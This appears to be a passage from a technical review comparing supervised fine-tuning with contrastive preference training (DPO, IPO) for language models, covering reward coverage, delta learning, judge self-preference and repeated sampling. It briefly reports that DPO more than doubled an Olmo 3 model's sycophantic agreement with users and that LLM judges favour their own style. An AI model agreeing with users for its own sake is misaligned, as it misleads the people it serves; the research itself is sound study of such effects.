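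The offline data contain ten responses per prompt from π_ref. Best-of-N fine-tuning imitates the highest-scoring one. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) keeps all ten, but with the usual setting of β = 0.1 and standardised rewards, a response one standard deviation above the mean counts e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as much as an average one, so in effect RWR also imitates only the top few. IPO, the contrastive method, trains on every pair of responses, up to 45 per prompt. The policy was a transformer with 0.9 million parameters. Tajwar and colleagues searched over ten learning rates and ran each experiment with five random seeds.

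On R₁, IPO learned a better policy than best-of-N and RWR, reaching a final reward of 0.82. It also earned more reward at a given KL divergence from π_ref, so its advantage did not come only from moving further from π_ref. On R₂, best-of-N did better than it had on R₁ but still trailed IPO. RWR was the best purely supervised method on R₂, and its gap to IPO was smaller than on R₁.

The result reversed in a simpler version with one-token responses, where best-of-N beat IPO on R₂. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that supervised methods do well enough with so few possible responses. A rough calculation supports this. With one-token responses, ten samples include a token within five places of the R₂ target more than 80% of the time, and any such token earns at least 0.78. With ten-token responses, at most about one sample in a million has all ten tokens that close to the target. R₂ puts the best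 token in the likely region, but the best complete response is extremely rare. The same is probably true of long answers from real language models, even when the model often gets each individual step right.

### Adding a negative term to best-of-N

IPO differs from best-of-N in more than its negative gradient, since it also uses all the pairs and has a target margin. To isolate the negative gradient, Tajwar and colleagues added one term to the best-of-N loss:

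L = −log π(y_best) + β · Σ log π(y_j),

where the sum runs over the other nine responses. Here β sets how hard the loss pushes those responses down, and it was usually 1. The change greatly improved best-of-N on both reward functions and closed most of its gap to IPO. This is the bandit experiment's most direct evidence for the negative gradient, because the samples and the response being imitated stayed the same.

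We can work out why the extra term has such a large effect for a policy with a separate logit for each response. Let b(y) be the probability that best-of-10 selects y. With β = 1, the average push on the logit of y is

- best-of-10: b(y) − π(y),
- best-of-10 with the negative term: 2b(y) − 10π_ref(y) + 8π(y).

At the start of training, π equals π_ref, and the second expression is exactly twice the first. Doubling the learning rate would have the same average effect, so the advantage must come from later steps or from less noisy gradients.

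The later steps are very different. In the tail case of the four-response example, best-of-10 selects D with probability 0.096, and plain best-of-10 stops pushing D up once the policy gives it that probability. With the negative term, the push at that point is 0.86, five times its initial value of 0.17, so the policy can raise D's probability more than tenfold, which is the most that best-of-10 allows.

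π(y) enters the second expression with a positive sign, so the update pushes a response up harder as it becomes more likely, and training has no stable stopping point. Tajwar and colleagues found that this loss can quickly diverge to −∞, and they had to stop lowering a response's probability once it fell below a threshold. IPO's target margin avoids this problem.

### Three tasks based on length

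The length tasks use language models and preference pairs, but a simple rule defines the true reward. In Min Length, shorter responses get higher reward, so the optimum is an empty response. The reference policy's typical response has 203 tokens, which puts the optimum far outside the policy's likely region. The preference data overlap well with the policy's responses.

In Mode Length, the preferred response is instead the one closer to 203 tokens. The optimum is then in the middle of the likely region, and the preference data cover it.

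Skew Length has the same goal as Min Length but different data. Tajwar and colleagues cut each response short with 95% probability, to a length drawn from an exponential distribution. The remaining responses are ordinary ones from the starting model. The preference data therefore contain many short responses that the reference policy would rarely write.

In Min Length and Skew Length, DPO produced shorter responses than Pref-FT and offline RWR. Its final responses averaged 1.0 tokens in Min Length and 11.8 in Skew Length. In Mode Length, all three methods performed about equally well.

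Pref-FT fails in Skew Length even though the data contain plenty of short responses. It imitates the shorter response in each pair. If both lengths come from the same exponential distribution, the shorter one averages half the mean, so even a perfect imitation would have an average length well above zero. DPO learns that shorter is better and can produce responses shorter than the typical preferred one. The same kind of extrapolation along a feature can find an optimum missing from the data. It worked here because the reward keeps improving as length falls to zero.

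DPO ended further from the optimum in Skew Length, which is a little surprising because short responses were common in the data. This is possibly because the pairs rarely included the long responses that the reference policy usually writes, so the loss had less direct control over them. However, the reported spread around the 11.8 average is 14.0, so the difference between the two tasks may not be reliable. DPO with freshly sampled responses reached a length of zero in Skew Length, so the remaining gap was not a limit of the contrastive loss itself.

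### Two datasets with realistic preferences

Tajwar and colleagues also compared DPO with Pref-FT on general instruction-following. In the AlpacaFarm experiment, Pythia-1.4B generated two responses to each prompt, and a "gold" reward model, a stand-in for human judgement, ranked them. In the UltraFeedback experiment, the responses came from several stronger models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the researchers trained Mistral-7B, which had already undergone SFT on GPT-3.5 responses.

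DPO improved the average gold reward more than Pref-FT in both experiments. Earlier results from the AlpacaFarm benchmark were similar. DPO and the reinforcement-learning method PPO ranked at the top, while supervised methods that condition on the reward did not beat ordinary SFT.

These results show that DPO's advantage extends beyond artificial rewards, but they are weaker evidence about coverage because Tajwar and colleagues did not measure where the optimum was. They inferred that it was outside the likely region from earlier work showing that preference labels tend to favour much longer responses. If the gold reward models share that bias, part of DPO's higher score may reflect longer answers rather than better ones.

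### How strong the evidence is

The experiments are good evidence that a negative gradient helps when the optimum is rare. It helped in the bandit problem, in both length tasks with a distant optimum, and when Tajwar and colleagues added it to best-of-N without changing anything else.

The claim that the methods perform similarly when the optimum is common has much weaker support. It rests on a tie in Mode Length and a narrower gap on R₂, where IPO still led. In Mode Length, the optimal policy is very close to the reference policy, so no method had much to gain, which may explain the tie. The tie therefore does not show that SFT could match DPO on a task where the model produces good responses fairly often but still has a lot to learn.

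Changing from Min Length to Mode Length also changes the shape of the reward, not just coverage. DPO's tendency to extrapolate helps with Min Length, where the reward keeps improving towards an extreme, but is of little use for Mode Length, where the target is in the middle. The bandit problem is a cleaner comparison because R₁ and R₂ have the same shape, and it is the one in which the gap narrowed but did not close.

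Tajwar and colleagues did not test the combination in which the model already writes the best responses often but the preference data come from somewhere else. This combination is common when developers train a capable model on a public dataset. The four-response example suggests that the two methods could differ greatly here. In the covered case, suppose another model writes the data and produces C 85% of the time and A, B and D 5% each.

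| Response | π_ref | Data | Pref-FT target | DPO with unlimited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (best) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.005 |

Pref-FT would make the policy much worse by mostly teaching it to imitate the other model. DPO would still reach the optimal policy, which depends on the reference policy and on how often each response wins, not on how often it appears. To do well, SFT therefore needs data that often contains the optimum, even when the optimum is in the model's likely region.

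Geng and colleagues came close to testing this missing combination when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on weaker models' responses, and SFT did far worse than DPO. They also ran DPO on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, using preferred responses from a 1.5B Qwen model that scored 11.4 points lower on average, and the trained model still gained 2.1 points. They didn't measure where the reward optimum was in either experiment, so the results don't fully replace the missing test.

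Tajwar and colleagues did not study how the quality of the reward model affects the results. The labels in the length tasks follow a fixed rule, so these tasks also do not test how well the methods perform with an unreliable judge. A wrong label makes Pref-FT imitate a bad response, while DPO also lowers the probability of a good one.

Tajwar and colleagues (2024) also tried more hyperparameter settings for DPO than for Pref-FT. In the language-model experiments, they searched over 20 combinations of learning rate and β for DPO, and four learning rates for Pref-FT, which has no β. The largest model they fine-tuned had only 7 billion parameters.

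### Later results on larger and newer models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare supervised and contrastive training on newer models. Their results are mixed, and none of the studies moved the reward optimum while keeping everything else fixed.

Pan and colleagues found that SFT and DPO performed about equally well where the coverage account would predict a clear win for DPO. They trained an 8B model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on UltraFeedback prompts with five responses each, ranked by a reward model. SFT on the best responses can be compared with offline DPO runs that used those same responses as the preferred ones in each pair.

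| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | TruthfulQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 62.1 | 76.8 |
| SFT on the best response | 35.8 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 61.6 | 79.5 |
| DPO, best against worst | 36.5 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 64.8 | 80.4 |
| DPO, best against second-best | 33.6 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 62.5 | 79.0 |
| DPO, second-worst against worst | 25.8 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 61.4 | 79.3 |

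On AlpacaEval 2, SFT scored between the two DPO runs that used the best responses. DPO did better than SFT on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The comparison is approximate because the SFT and DPO results come from separate experiments.

The starting model's AlpacaEval 2 score of 12.7 suggests that it seldom wrote responses as good as the best ones in the data, as in Skew Length, where DPO won. The outcome probably differed here because the preferred responses were the best of five from a varied pool, whereas those in Skew Length were still well short of the optimum. SFT therefore had a good target, and DPO had less to gain by going beyond it. The last row of the table fits this explanation. When the preferred response was only the second-worst, DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score fell by almost 11 points, so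 the contrastive loss did not make up for the absence of good responses.

Results on verifiable reasoning problems suggest that the choice of method matters less once a model can solve most of them. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains models to produce formal reasoning that a program can check, compares SFT and DPO at three model sizes. At 4B, both versions solved 7,213 problems at least once, only the DPO version solved another 25, and only the SFT version solved another 8. At 27B, only the DPO version solved 7 problems, and the SFT version solved none that the DPO version missed. DPO still made the 27B model more reliable, raising the rate of answers that were both correct and verified by 4.6 percentage points.

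The two methods can also complement each other. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested whether DPO still needs an earlier round of SFT on the model's own successful samples.

| Model | Before either stage | DPO only | SFT on selected samples, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 31.0% | 37.1% | 42.8% |
| 27B | 79.0% | 78.8% | 79.6% |

For the 8B model, DPO alone achieved about half of the total gain. Skipping the SFT stage reduced the number of preference pairs by only 7%, so a shortage of pairs does not explain this. The 27B model hardly improved with either recipe. As in Mode Length, two recipes can score about the same because neither improves the model much.

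*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) found that the better method changed with model size. It measured the GSM8K accuracy of Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5B to 7B.

| Model size | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.6% | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| 1.5B | 31.2% | 54.4% | 49.1% |
| 3B | 10.7% | 18.4% | 14.4% |
| 7B | 75.8% | 76.4% | 83.9% |

SFT and DPO trained on different data in these experiments, so the results may not contradict the coverage account, even though DPO's clearest win came where the model already produced correct answers most often. SFT imitated the dataset's reference solutions, while DPO used pairs of the model's own responses. A small model that fails most problems can learn a lot from reference solutions, but a 7B model that already solves three quarters of them may gain little from copying solutions in a different style. The 7B experiment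 would then be similar to the combination that Tajwar and colleagues left out, but with a different data source for each method. SFT on the preferred responses in DPO's pairs would have been a better comparison.

Formatting also affects Li's results. The 3B model scored 10.7% before training under strict answer-format rules but 62.9% under looser ones, so that row mostly measures formatting. At 7B, the looser rules would raise the SFT score by 3.9 points and reduce its gap to DPO's reported score from 7.4 points to 3.5. The 7B runs also used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, though a comparison at 3B found little difference between LoRA and full training. The 1.5B result is the most secure, with SFT ahead by 5.3 points over three seeds, but the same models differed by only half a point on the harder MATH benchmark.

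The largest recent gap in a comparison with matched prompts comes from reinforcement learning, not offline DPO. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared best-of-N-style fine-tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. GRPO lowers the likelihood of below-average responses and keeps sampling from the current model. With a 4B Qwen model on a synthetic counting task, GRPO led by 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points across three sets of prompts. Repeating the supervised method for three rounds with new samples closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. The rest could come from the negative gradient on below-average responses or from GRPO's more frequent sampling, and the experiment does not separate the two.

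## Responses written by a stronger or a weaker model

Developers usually cannot move the reward optimum as Tajwar and colleagues did, but they can choose which model writes the training responses. That choice can reverse the ranking of SFT and DPO. SFT alone did as well as SFT followed by DPO when one strong model both wrote the responses and judged the results. When the responses came from models no better than the one being trained, SFT made the trained model worse, but DPO on the same responses often improved it.

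### Learning from the judge's own responses

Sharma and colleagues asked in early 2024 whether a strong model is more useful as a teacher or as a judge. They used pre-trained models from several families, including Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek, and single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a public dataset whose responses come from GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Claude served as the teacher, and GPT-4 or Claude as the judge.

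Their contrastive recipe began with SFT on the teacher's responses to 10% of the prompts, because a trial with Llama 7B had shown that SFT on the rest added little. For each remaining prompt, they paired a teacher response with a student response, used the judge to pick the better one, and trained with DPO. They compared this recipe with SFT on all the prompts. The same judge, with the same prompt template, then scored every model on the original AlpacaEval, which has 805 instructions and uses an older OpenAI model as the baseline.

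With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, the DPO stage could raise the win rate by more than 10 points, although Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's labels. But SFT alone on the judge's responses matched or beat this recipe for every base model, whether the judge was GPT-4 or Claude. When the judge was also the teacher, the DPO stage added little or nothing.

Comparing SFT on GPT-4's responses with DPO on GPT-4's labels does not isolate the effect of the loss, because only the SFT run trained on text that GPT-4 had written. The runs in which GPT-4 both wrote the training responses and labeled the preferences are a better test.

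### Was poor exploration to blame?

Sharma and colleagues illustrate one explanation with a bandit problem that has 100 possible actions. The teacher's actions centre on the 80th percentile of true reward, and the student's on the 40th. They ran SFT on 500,000 of the teacher's actions. For preference learning, they drew 500,000 pairs from the student, labelled them with the true reward, fitted a reward model and calculated the optimal policy for β = 0.1. This policy did better than the student but much worse than the SFT policy, because the student's pairs contained too few high-reward actions. A smaller β would help in theory, but the policy would also exploit errors in the fitted reward.

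In the language-model experiments, by contrast, every pair included a teacher response. Sharma and colleagues chose this design because it produced better models than pairs of student responses. When GPT-4 was the teacher, the pairs therefore contained many of the good responses that the bandit's student rarely produced. Poor exploration may well limit a method that samples only from a weak student, but it cannot fully explain why DPO added so little here.

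They also tested whether Llama 7B gained so little because its own responses made poor training data. They trained Llama 7B on pairs built from Mistral 7B's responses, and Mistral 7B on pairs built from Llama 7B's.

| Model trained | Win rate with Llama 7B's pairs | Win rate with Mistral 7B's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the pairs moved each model's win rate by 2.6 points, while changing the model moved it by 23.5. The 2.6-point change is not much more than noise, since each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the base model itself may limit how much it can learn from preferences. But the table is weaker evidence than it looks. If these pairs followed the usual design, one response in every pair came from the teacher in all four runs, so the swap replaced only the other response.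 The 23.5-point gap also includes any lead Mistral 7B had before DPO.

The DPO gradient suggests a simpler reason. Suppose the judge nearly always prefers the teacher's response. The rejected responses are then ordinary samples from π_ref, and their average gradient is zero at the start of training. What remains is

∇L_DPO = −(β/2) · E[∇log π(y_teacher)],

which is β/2 times the gradient of SFT on the teacher's responses. DPO therefore begins as more SFT on the same teacher, and SFT on 10% of the prompts had already captured most of what SFT could give.

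This explanation is incomplete too. If GPT-4 also preferred most GPT-3.5 responses to the student's, DPO began in the same way when GPT-3.5 was the teacher, yet it added more than 10 points. Tajwar and colleagues' interpretation accounts for the difference. If GPT-4 ranks responses like its own highest, the reward optimum is close to GPT-4's text and far from GPT-3.5's. A student trained on GPT-4's text therefore has less far to move than one trained on GPT-3.5's. But neither group measured where the optimum was, and Sharma and colleagues point out that GPT-4 would not necessarily rank its own responses highest.

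### When a judge favours its own style

GPT-4 might rank its own responses highly because they are better, or because it gives higher ranks to text that resembles its own. If the second reason dominates, the experiments show mainly that a student model can rank higher with GPT-4 as the judge by imitating GPT-4's responses.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) defines this problem formally. Leakage occurs when a judge scores a student higher than an unrelated judge of similar ability would, because the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data. Sharma and colleagues' design is exposed to this risk. They used the same model for labelling and scoring partly to give preference training its best chance, since DPO then optimises the preferences that decide the score, but this choice also favours SFT on the judge's own text. Their runs with Claude do not rule out leakage, because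 Claude again filled both roles.

More recent evidence suggests that the bias is real and hard to remove. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied models that ranked answers to medical questions. To separate bias from quality, it compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the rank a panel of outside judges gave the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the panel did, even when the writers' names were hidden. Revealing the names made the bias about 8% smaller, and removing the scoring rubric did not weaken it. Judges favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount.

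The bias matters for Sharma and colleagues' results if it extends to a student that has learned to write like the judge. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges favoured models that behave similarly to them, and other work that links self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge. SFT on GPT-4's responses makes a student more similar to GPT-4 and its text more predictable to GPT-4, so both findings suggest that the student's score would be inflated. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes research from 2024 in which models that were better at recognising their own text, GPT-4 and Llama 2 among them, also favoured it more. Recognition may not be the cause, because *Beyond the Surface* (2025) treats response style and post-training data as two further factors and tries to reduce the bias by changing them.

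Some of SFT's advantage in these experiments was therefore probably bias, though nobody has measured how much. Scoring GPT-4's students with Claude, and Claude's students with GPT-4, would have been a good test. The bias does not refute the coverage account, because the reward in these experiments is whatever the judge prefers, and if the judge prefers its own style, its own responses cover the optimum better. But it weakens the claim that SFT produced better models, rather than models that the judge scored higher.

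### Preferred responses no better than the student's own

Geng and colleagues studied the opposite situation, in which the preferred response in each pair is no better than what the student already writes. Their delta learning hypothesis states that for some such pairs, SFT on the preferred response hurts or at best does nothing, while preference training makes the student's responses better than the preferred one. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair.

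When trained on responses from weak models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct showed the same pattern as the 8B Llama model, with its average score falling from 57.8 to 54.0 after SFT and rising to 59.0 after DPO. SFT hurt the 8B model most on AlpacaEval 2, where it cut the score from 24.9 to 8.9, while DPO raised it to 26.3.

In a more artificial experiment, Geng and colleagues showed how far the student can move beyond its data. They defined quality as the number of sections with bold headings in a response. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 such sections.

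| Training | Preferred response | Rejected response | Sections after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 sections | none | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 sections | none | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 sections | none | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

SFT on three-section responses trained the model to write fewer sections. DPO on the same responses, paired with two-section ones, trained it to write more, and it eventually turned almost every word into a heading. DPO extrapolated in the same way in the Min Length task, where it reached almost empty responses. The extrapolation is of little use here because few readers would want a response with 81 headings.

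To test the idea at a realistic scale, Geng and colleagues replaced the preference data for Tülu 3, a family of openly documented models. The original developers had used strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, to answer 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o had scored the responses at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, but used a small model to write all the preferred responses and a smaller one from the same family to write all the rejected ones. They assumed that the larger model's response was better instead of using a judge.

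| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the preferred responses | Student's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several strong models | 63.0 |

Training on the best of the cheap datasets worked as well as training on the original, although GPT-4o rated its preferred responses lower, at 3.98 out of 5 compared with 4.44. GPT-4o mostly supported the assumption that the larger model's response is better, agreeing with it on 80.5% of pairs, and using GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average score of 62.9. The same method raised a second student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's original preference data.

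Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5B to 72B. The student's gains grew with the delta up to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. SFT helped only when the teacher was stronger than the student. DPO with the 3B model's responses as preferred gave a larger gain than SFT on the 72B model's responses.

That last result seems to contradict Sharma and colleagues, who found SFT on a strong teacher's responses hard to beat. However, their students were pre-trained models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, whereas Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already been trained on responses from people and from GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that further SFT may have helped it less as a result.

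Two datasets made the student worse despite a positive delta. In both, the preferred responses came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or the 14B model. DPO lowered the likelihood of both responses in each pair. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the student's own, because the student then learns to avoid good behaviour.

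### How two weak models can improve a stronger one

A formula from Pan and colleagues helps explain these gains. Suppose one distribution, π_w, produces the preferred responses and another, π_l, independently produces the rejected ones. For any two responses a and b, the data then contain "a preferred to b" in proportion to π_w(a)π_l(b), and the reverse in proportion to π_w(b)π_l(a). DPO fits β times the margin to the log of the ratio between these two numbers, which gives

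π_DPO(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · (π_w(y)/π_l(y))^(1/β).

The formula holds even if the preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. It fits delta learning well because the two distributions in delta learning are two language models.

Suppose that all answers are either good or bad. The student gives a good answer 50% of the time, the model that writes the preferred responses 40%, and the model that writes the rejected ones 20%. SFT on the preferred responses would pull the student down to 40%. DPO instead depends on the ratio between the two models' odds of a good answer. These odds are 2:3 for the preferred model and 1:4 for the rejected one, so the ratio is about 2.7. With β = 1, DPO multiplies the student's odds by this ratio, so the student gives good answers 73% of the time. With β = 0.5, it multiplies them by the square of the ratio, and the student gives good answers 88% of the time.

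In this example, the preferred answer is good and the rejected one bad in 32% of pairs. The labels are wrongly reversed in 12%, and in the other 56% both answers are equally good, so the label is uninformative. DPO can still find the right direction because the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones.

Geng and colleagues prove a related result for a linear classifier. The inputs x come from a standard normal distribution, and the correct label depends on which side of a plane x falls, as given by a parameter vector θ*. A classifier's accuracy then depends only on the cosine of the angle between its own parameter vector and θ*. Call this cosine α₀ for the student, α_c for the better teacher and α_r for the worse one. Training raises the probability of the better teacher's label and lowers that of the worse teacher's label. On average, each step moves the student in the direction

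v = θ_c/‖θ_c‖ − θ_r/‖θ_r‖.

The component of v along θ* is α_c − α_r, which is positive however poor the teachers are, provided that one is better than the other. The rest of v comes from the teachers' errors. The student improves at first if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · s,

where s measures how far the errors in v point the same way as the student's existing errors. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so s is usually close to zero and most pairs of teachers satisfy the condition.

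The condition guarantees some improvement, but it may be tiny. For example, a student with an accuracy of 79.5% (α₀ = 0.8) might learn from teachers with accuracies of 70.5% and 63.1% (cosines of 0.6 and 0.4). If all three make unrelated errors, the student peaks at 79.6%, and training it indefinitely would lower its accuracy to 55%. If the two teachers' errors point in the same direction, they mostly cancel in v, and the student can reach 86.3%. The example gives a reason to pair models from the same family, which are likely to share many faults, and to stop training early.

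### Olmo 3's preference data

*Olmo 3* uses delta learning to train its reasoning models, although the preferred responses were not weak. In its 200,000 pairs, the preferred response comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. The developers filtered only the preferred responses, because they thought a wrong rejected response might make the contrast more useful. They also chose delta learning because the usual recipe needs a varied pool of models, and few open models show their reasoning.

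The student that got worse after further SFT on Qwen3 32B's reasoning had already trained on about 2.3 million examples, many of them with reasoning from other strong models. Its developers concluded that it was close to the limit of what it could learn by imitation. They also found that it was important to stop DPO early, and that reinforcement learning improved the model more after DPO than directly after SFT.

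For the Olmo 3 models that answer without extended reasoning, the developers combined delta learning with judge-labelled pairs and found them complementary. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an Olmo 3 mixture of 125,000 pairs from the two Qwen3 models, 125,000 pairs with GPT labels and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. It also reports that, as a side effect, the 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing with the user for its own sake) more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on the GPT-labelled pairs alone led to a lower rate than training on the Qwen3 pairs alone.

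### What else differs between the two models

This kind of side effect is unsurprising, because the formula for π_DPO applies to any trait on which the two models differ. Suppose the student uses bullet points in 50% of its answers, the larger model in 80% and the smaller one in 30%. With β = 1, DPO would raise the student's share to 90%, whether or not bullet points improve the answers.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that this is a serious weakness of data from a single pair of models. They prove that a classifier that sees only one trait can identify the preferred response with accuracy

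½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|,

where p_c and p_r are the rates at which the two models show that trait. For the bullet points, the accuracy is 75%. Collecting more data from the same two models does not reduce it. If many models write the responses and the labels follow quality, the model that uses more bullet points is sometimes on the preferred side and sometimes on the rejected side, so the trait becomes less informative.

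To test this, Curci and colleagues took the preference data of a 1B OLMo 2 model, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models, and made new versions in which a single pair of models wrote all the responses. The original data raised the student's average over four benchmarks by 4.8 points from 38.75, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Students from other families, with up to 8 billion parameters, also did better with the original data. But students trained with DPO learned to tell preferred from rejected responses about 27% more accurately on the single-pair data. Curci and colleagues take this as a sign that the students were learning to recognise which model had written a response.

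Length was one obvious clue to which response was preferred. Qwen3 4B's response was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs, whereas the preferred response was longer in 55% of the original pairs. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such difference in length and still gave poor results. Formatting may have been the clue in those pairs. On mathematics problems, a simple classifier given only formatting features, such as bold text and hash marks, separated preferred from rejected responses well for one pair of models and perfectly for another.

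Curci and colleagues then drew responses from nine models, again without a judge, and used the models' benchmark scores to decide which response to prefer. This improved the average gain for three of four students. Gemma 2 2B, for example, gained 2.0 points, compared with 0.8 from single pairs. Even with this added variety, the results fell well short of those from the judged data.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the success of single pairs in Geng and colleagues' experiments. The two groups used different students, prompts and generating models, any of which could explain the discrepancy. The balance between useful and useless differences may vary between pairs of models. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that response pairs from the 7B and 3B versions of ZeroSearch, a search agent, lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a question-answering benchmark.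 It also checked the assumption about size against known answers. In most pairs both responses were wrong, so correctness could not rank them. Among the rest, the larger model's response was correct in 84.5% to 89.1% of pairs on agent tasks, but in only about 66% on reasoning tasks.

The student may also learn something useful other than correctness. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) had Nemotron-4B answer 3,500 mathematics problems and used the responses to train Nemotron-8B with DPO. The student's score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in every condition, including one in which all the preferred answers were wrong and all the rejected answers were right. By contrast, reversing the pairs removed the gain in Geng and colleagues' experiment with self-written responses. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement in the mathematics experiment depended on which response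 in each pair was preferred.

### How much does the quality of the preferred response matter?

Pan and colleagues argue that how well DPO works depends largely on the quality of the preferred response and much less on the gap between the two responses, which appears to contradict delta learning. They started from the same student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and used UltraFeedback responses scored by a reward model to build six datasets that varied quality and gap separately.

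| Average score of preferred responses | Average gap to rejected responses | AlpacaEval 2 after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

Quality and gap are on the same scale here, so we can compare their effects. With the gap roughly constant, increasing quality by one point raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 2.3 to 4.0 points. With the preferred responses unchanged, widening the gap by one point raised the score by 0.3 to 0.9 points. This is good evidence that better preferred responses help, at least on this benchmark.

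Pan and colleagues go further and describe the quality of the preferred response as a ceiling on what the student can learn, but their own formula does not imply this. In the example with good and bad answers, improving the better model from 40% to 60% good answers has the same effect as worsening the other model from 20% to 10%. After either change, training multiplies the student's odds of giving a good answer by 6 when β = 1. They also prove that DPO leaves the likelihood of a good response unchanged if that response never appears in the data. This result cannot hold in general for a language model, because its responses share parameters, and the student that went from 6 bold sections to 81 is a clear exception.

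Geng and colleagues' results directly contradict a ceiling near the quality of the preferred responses. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2, but training on its responses paired with those of the 1.5B model raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's score from 12.2 to 36.1. Pan and colleagues' best offline dataset raised the same student's score to 36.5. The comparison is not strict, because Geng and colleagues used several times as many prompts, but such a ceiling would have kept their student's score near 17.8. Pan and colleagues' data are also evidence against the ceiling, since even pairs of the second-worst and worst responses doubled the student's score.

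The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that widening the gap helps little once it is large enough, and that poor preferred responses reduce the gain. Geng and colleagues saw this reduction when they took preferred responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a model much weaker than the student. The papers disagree on whether improving the preferred responses beyond the student's own level helps. Geng and colleagues saw little further benefit, averaged over 11 benchmarks, while Pan and colleagues saw large gains, mainly on AlpacaEval 2. When Pan and colleagues compared high-quality and low-quality datasets that both had a large gap, scores differed by 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but by only 0.7 to 3.1 points on MMLU, IFEval and GSM8K.

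The two groups may disagree partly because they studied different ranges of quality. If the poorer preferred responses in Pan and colleagues' datasets were worse than what Tülu-3-8B-SFT writes by itself, their gains fall in the range where Geng and colleagues also found that quality matters. Scoring the student's own responses with the same reward model would show whether they were.

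## Sampling again from the current model

A developer can also generate data from the model being trained, sampling again after each round. If the first round makes good responses more common, the second batch contains more of them, so the data move towards the reward optimum along with the policy. This can get around the limit on selection, because one round of best-of-N multiplies a response's probability by at most N, but later rounds can multiply it again.

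### Repeated selection

Suppose a model learns the best-of-N distribution exactly and then generates the samples for the next round. Each new sample is as good as the best of N original draws, so the best of N new samples is as good as the best of N² original ones. After k rounds, the policy is the same as after a single round of best-of-N^k. If the scorer makes no mistakes, a best response with starting probability p then has probability

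1 − (1 − p)^(N^k).

In the tail case of the four-response example, where D starts at 0.01, this gives the following results.

| Rounds of best-of-8 | Samples per prompt | Equivalent single round | Probability of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | best-of-8 | 0.077 |
| 2 | 16 | best-of-64 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 24 | best-of-512 | 0.99 |

Three rounds with a total of 24 samples per prompt have the same effect as one round with 512. In the covered case, the first round already brings B to 0.94, so further rounds can add little. The saving grows as the optimum gets rarer. A response with an initial probability of one in a million would reach 0.88 after seven rounds, or 56 samples per prompt, while a single round would need about two million samples.

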